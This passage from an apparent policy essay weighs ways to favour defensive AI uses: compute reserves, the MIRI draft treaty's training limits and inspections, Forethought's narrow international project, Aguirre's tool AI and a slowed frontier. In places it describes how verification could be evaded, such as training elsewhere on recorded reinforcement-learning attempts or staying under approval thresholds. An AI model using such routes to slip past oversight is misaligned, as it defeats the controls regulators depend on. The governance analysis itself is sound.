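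Turning a model into a tool means adapting it to a particular workplace and testing it there. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that American national laboratories provide simulated control systems for this, and that governments pay engineers to work inside hospitals and utilities that can't hire their own. Most of this would add little to general capabilities. But they also suggest that developers train models on data for patching and other skills that favour defence. If a frontier company put that data into its next general model, a programme meant to share access would also be helping to train general models.

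Restricting access to a model limits misuse, but it doesn't undo the progress made in training it, and the developer's own researchers can still use the model and learn from it. Only a limit on the developer's own use, such as the waiting period Amodei has proposed, would slow the progress they make with it. Giving an existing model to one more hospital advances capabilities only through the fees the hospital pays and whatever the developer learns from the hospital's use.

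### Reserving computing power for defence

Developers could also divert chips from training to defensive work. Forethought expects that as AI takes over research, the allocation of computing power will increasingly determine which applications improve fastest. It therefore wants people to persuade companies and governments in advance to support the most important applications.

Diverting chips from training models to scanning code is the one option that can slow frontier progress while protecting people. It could weaken protection later, since a delayed model might have been better at defence. A developer can also cancel the slowdown by buying more chips.

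OpenAI made a similar promise in July 2023, but for safety research rather than security. It pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI far more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it covered only a fifth of the chips the company had at the time, so the reserved share would have shrunk as the company grew. If a company's computing power triples every year, the reserved chips make up under 7% of the total after one year and little more than 2% after two. A promise to reserve a share of each year's capacity would avoid this problem.

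Outsiders would also need to know that the chips weren't training models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, suggests a way to check. Training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so chips joined by slow cables can run a large model but can't practically train one. A defence reserve could use slow cables too. However, much of reinforcement learning consists of a model attempting tasks, which slowly connected chips can do. A developer could record the model's attempts during security scans and train on them elsewhere.

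### International projects that favour helpful capabilities

Many proposals for an international AI project would give it control of all frontier training. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* objects that this would block the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous ones. The note, a self-described work in progress, proposes a narrower monopoly. Only the international project could do training runs that used more than a set amount of computing power and aimed to build AI that could automate AI research, automate chip design, or produce something as dangerous as an engineered pathogen.

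Companies could still train other large models, either with a licence or under a law that banned only the dangerous capabilities. Inspectors might test a model at intervals during training or work inside the company. Forethought thinks this is enforceable because few companies can afford such large training runs, and those companies could still make good profits from what remained legal.

Governments would meanwhile encourage AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical questions, negotiation and teaching. They could offer grants and prizes, build the tools themselves or promise to buy a system that reached a certain standard. Forethought hopes these tools will surpass people in their fields by as much as today's best chess programs surpass human players, before more dangerous general systems arrive.

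The proposal would be easy to apply to a protein model but much harder to apply to software security, where the helpful and dangerous skills overlap. A frontier model for patching might have to come from the international project. Forethought acknowledges that someone might fine-tune a permitted model until it had prohibited skills, and a commenter on the note doubted that anyone could clearly separate AI that can do AI research from AI that can't. The same doubt applies to the forecasting and policy tools on Forethought's list, because they too depend on general judgment.

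### What could continue if frontier training stopped

Most defences in use today could continue under a halt. Companies could keep screening DNA orders and running fuzzers, programmers could keep moving old code to memory-safe languages, and existing models could keep looking for flaws. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, data centres could keep running existing models as long as inspectors could verify that they weren't training prohibited ones.

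The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. Runs above 10²² would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who could examine the code and data. Smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would permit research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, if it doesn't advance general capabilities.

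These limits would cover some narrow models as well as general ones. ESM3 and Evo 2 both took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, so a new biological model of that size would need an exemption. The draft's article on training mentions exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, and it allows others, but it doesn't name software security.

Small training runs could still improve general models. At six operations per parameter per token, RedSage's security training took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10⁹), or 5.8 × 10²⁰ operations, far below the level that needs approval. Training on patching records improved Qwen3-32B's general terminal skills, and one pass through 4,000 such records would also fall below that level unless they averaged more than 13 million tokens each. The treaty's research limits might cover a new training method, but it is less clear that they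 would cover an existing method applied to new security data.

Scaffolds could also keep improving, because the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. This would help defenders, but also attackers with open-weight models, which Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall. Since the models on both sides would no longer change much, defenders could fix the flaws those models can find without a stronger model exposing more every few months.

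The treaty assumes that running existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, but warned that monitoring would become harder if capabilities kept advancing. By September 2026, Amodei said that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Inspectors would now have to distinguish an agent repairing a hospital's software from one improving a training program, without seeing everything the hospital does.

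Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks defence is the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. In remarks quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), he says people will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection, though "we must not let that become an excuse for recklessness". A halt that everyone observed would weaken this argument, because new rogue agents would be little stronger than existing ones. There would still be the worry that a government might keep training in secret.

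Scher and colleagues don't expect defences to make superintelligence safe. Even if software can eventually be made secure, they expect a period in which AI can attack systems that nobody has had time to protect. They also think superintelligence could create weapons that have no workable defence. A halt would give defenders time to protect those systems and, while it lasted, would prevent superintelligence from creating such weapons.

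### Tool AI and a slower frontier

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes a permanent role for limited systems, which he calls tool AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) argues for building these instead of AGI and superintelligence, at least for now. He attributes the danger to combining high autonomy, generality and capability. A program that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general and AlphaGo is extremely capable at one game, but each has only one of the three properties. Systems with two are more useful and need more careful control.

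A patching agent that works for days without supervision may have a lot of all three. Aguirre would prefer to divide such work among components that people can monitor. For example, an older model could draft a patch, ordinary software could test it and a person could approve it. The combination might be very capable even if no single part came close to AGI. It is also a scaffold, so its general parts could spread to other projects in the same way.

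In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same work, Aguirre calls for a national effort to use AI to rewrite existing software in forms that engineers can prove secure. He also wants research on proving that an AI system has particular features, such as a working off switch. He accepts that some benefits, including medical ones, would come later with limited tools, and he answers only "maybe" to whether people can manage such tools. Because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, he wants strong restrictions on what developers release. Those restrictions could deprive defenders of a useful fallback, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

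The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, wants to slow frontier AI development, not stop it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes its proposal for the major powers to agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, while several companies in different countries advance slowly under verification. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the proposal, wants progress that might otherwise take a year to take perhaps a decade. At a tenth of the speed, an advance that would have taken five weeks would take nearly a year. A water utility that needs six months to patch its systems could finish before the next advance arrived, and would still get better models over time.

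Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. That would include training methods, which rivals could copy. Copying would mostly help slower companies catch up as long as the agreed limits held, but if the agreement collapsed, every company would have the others' methods when the race resumed.
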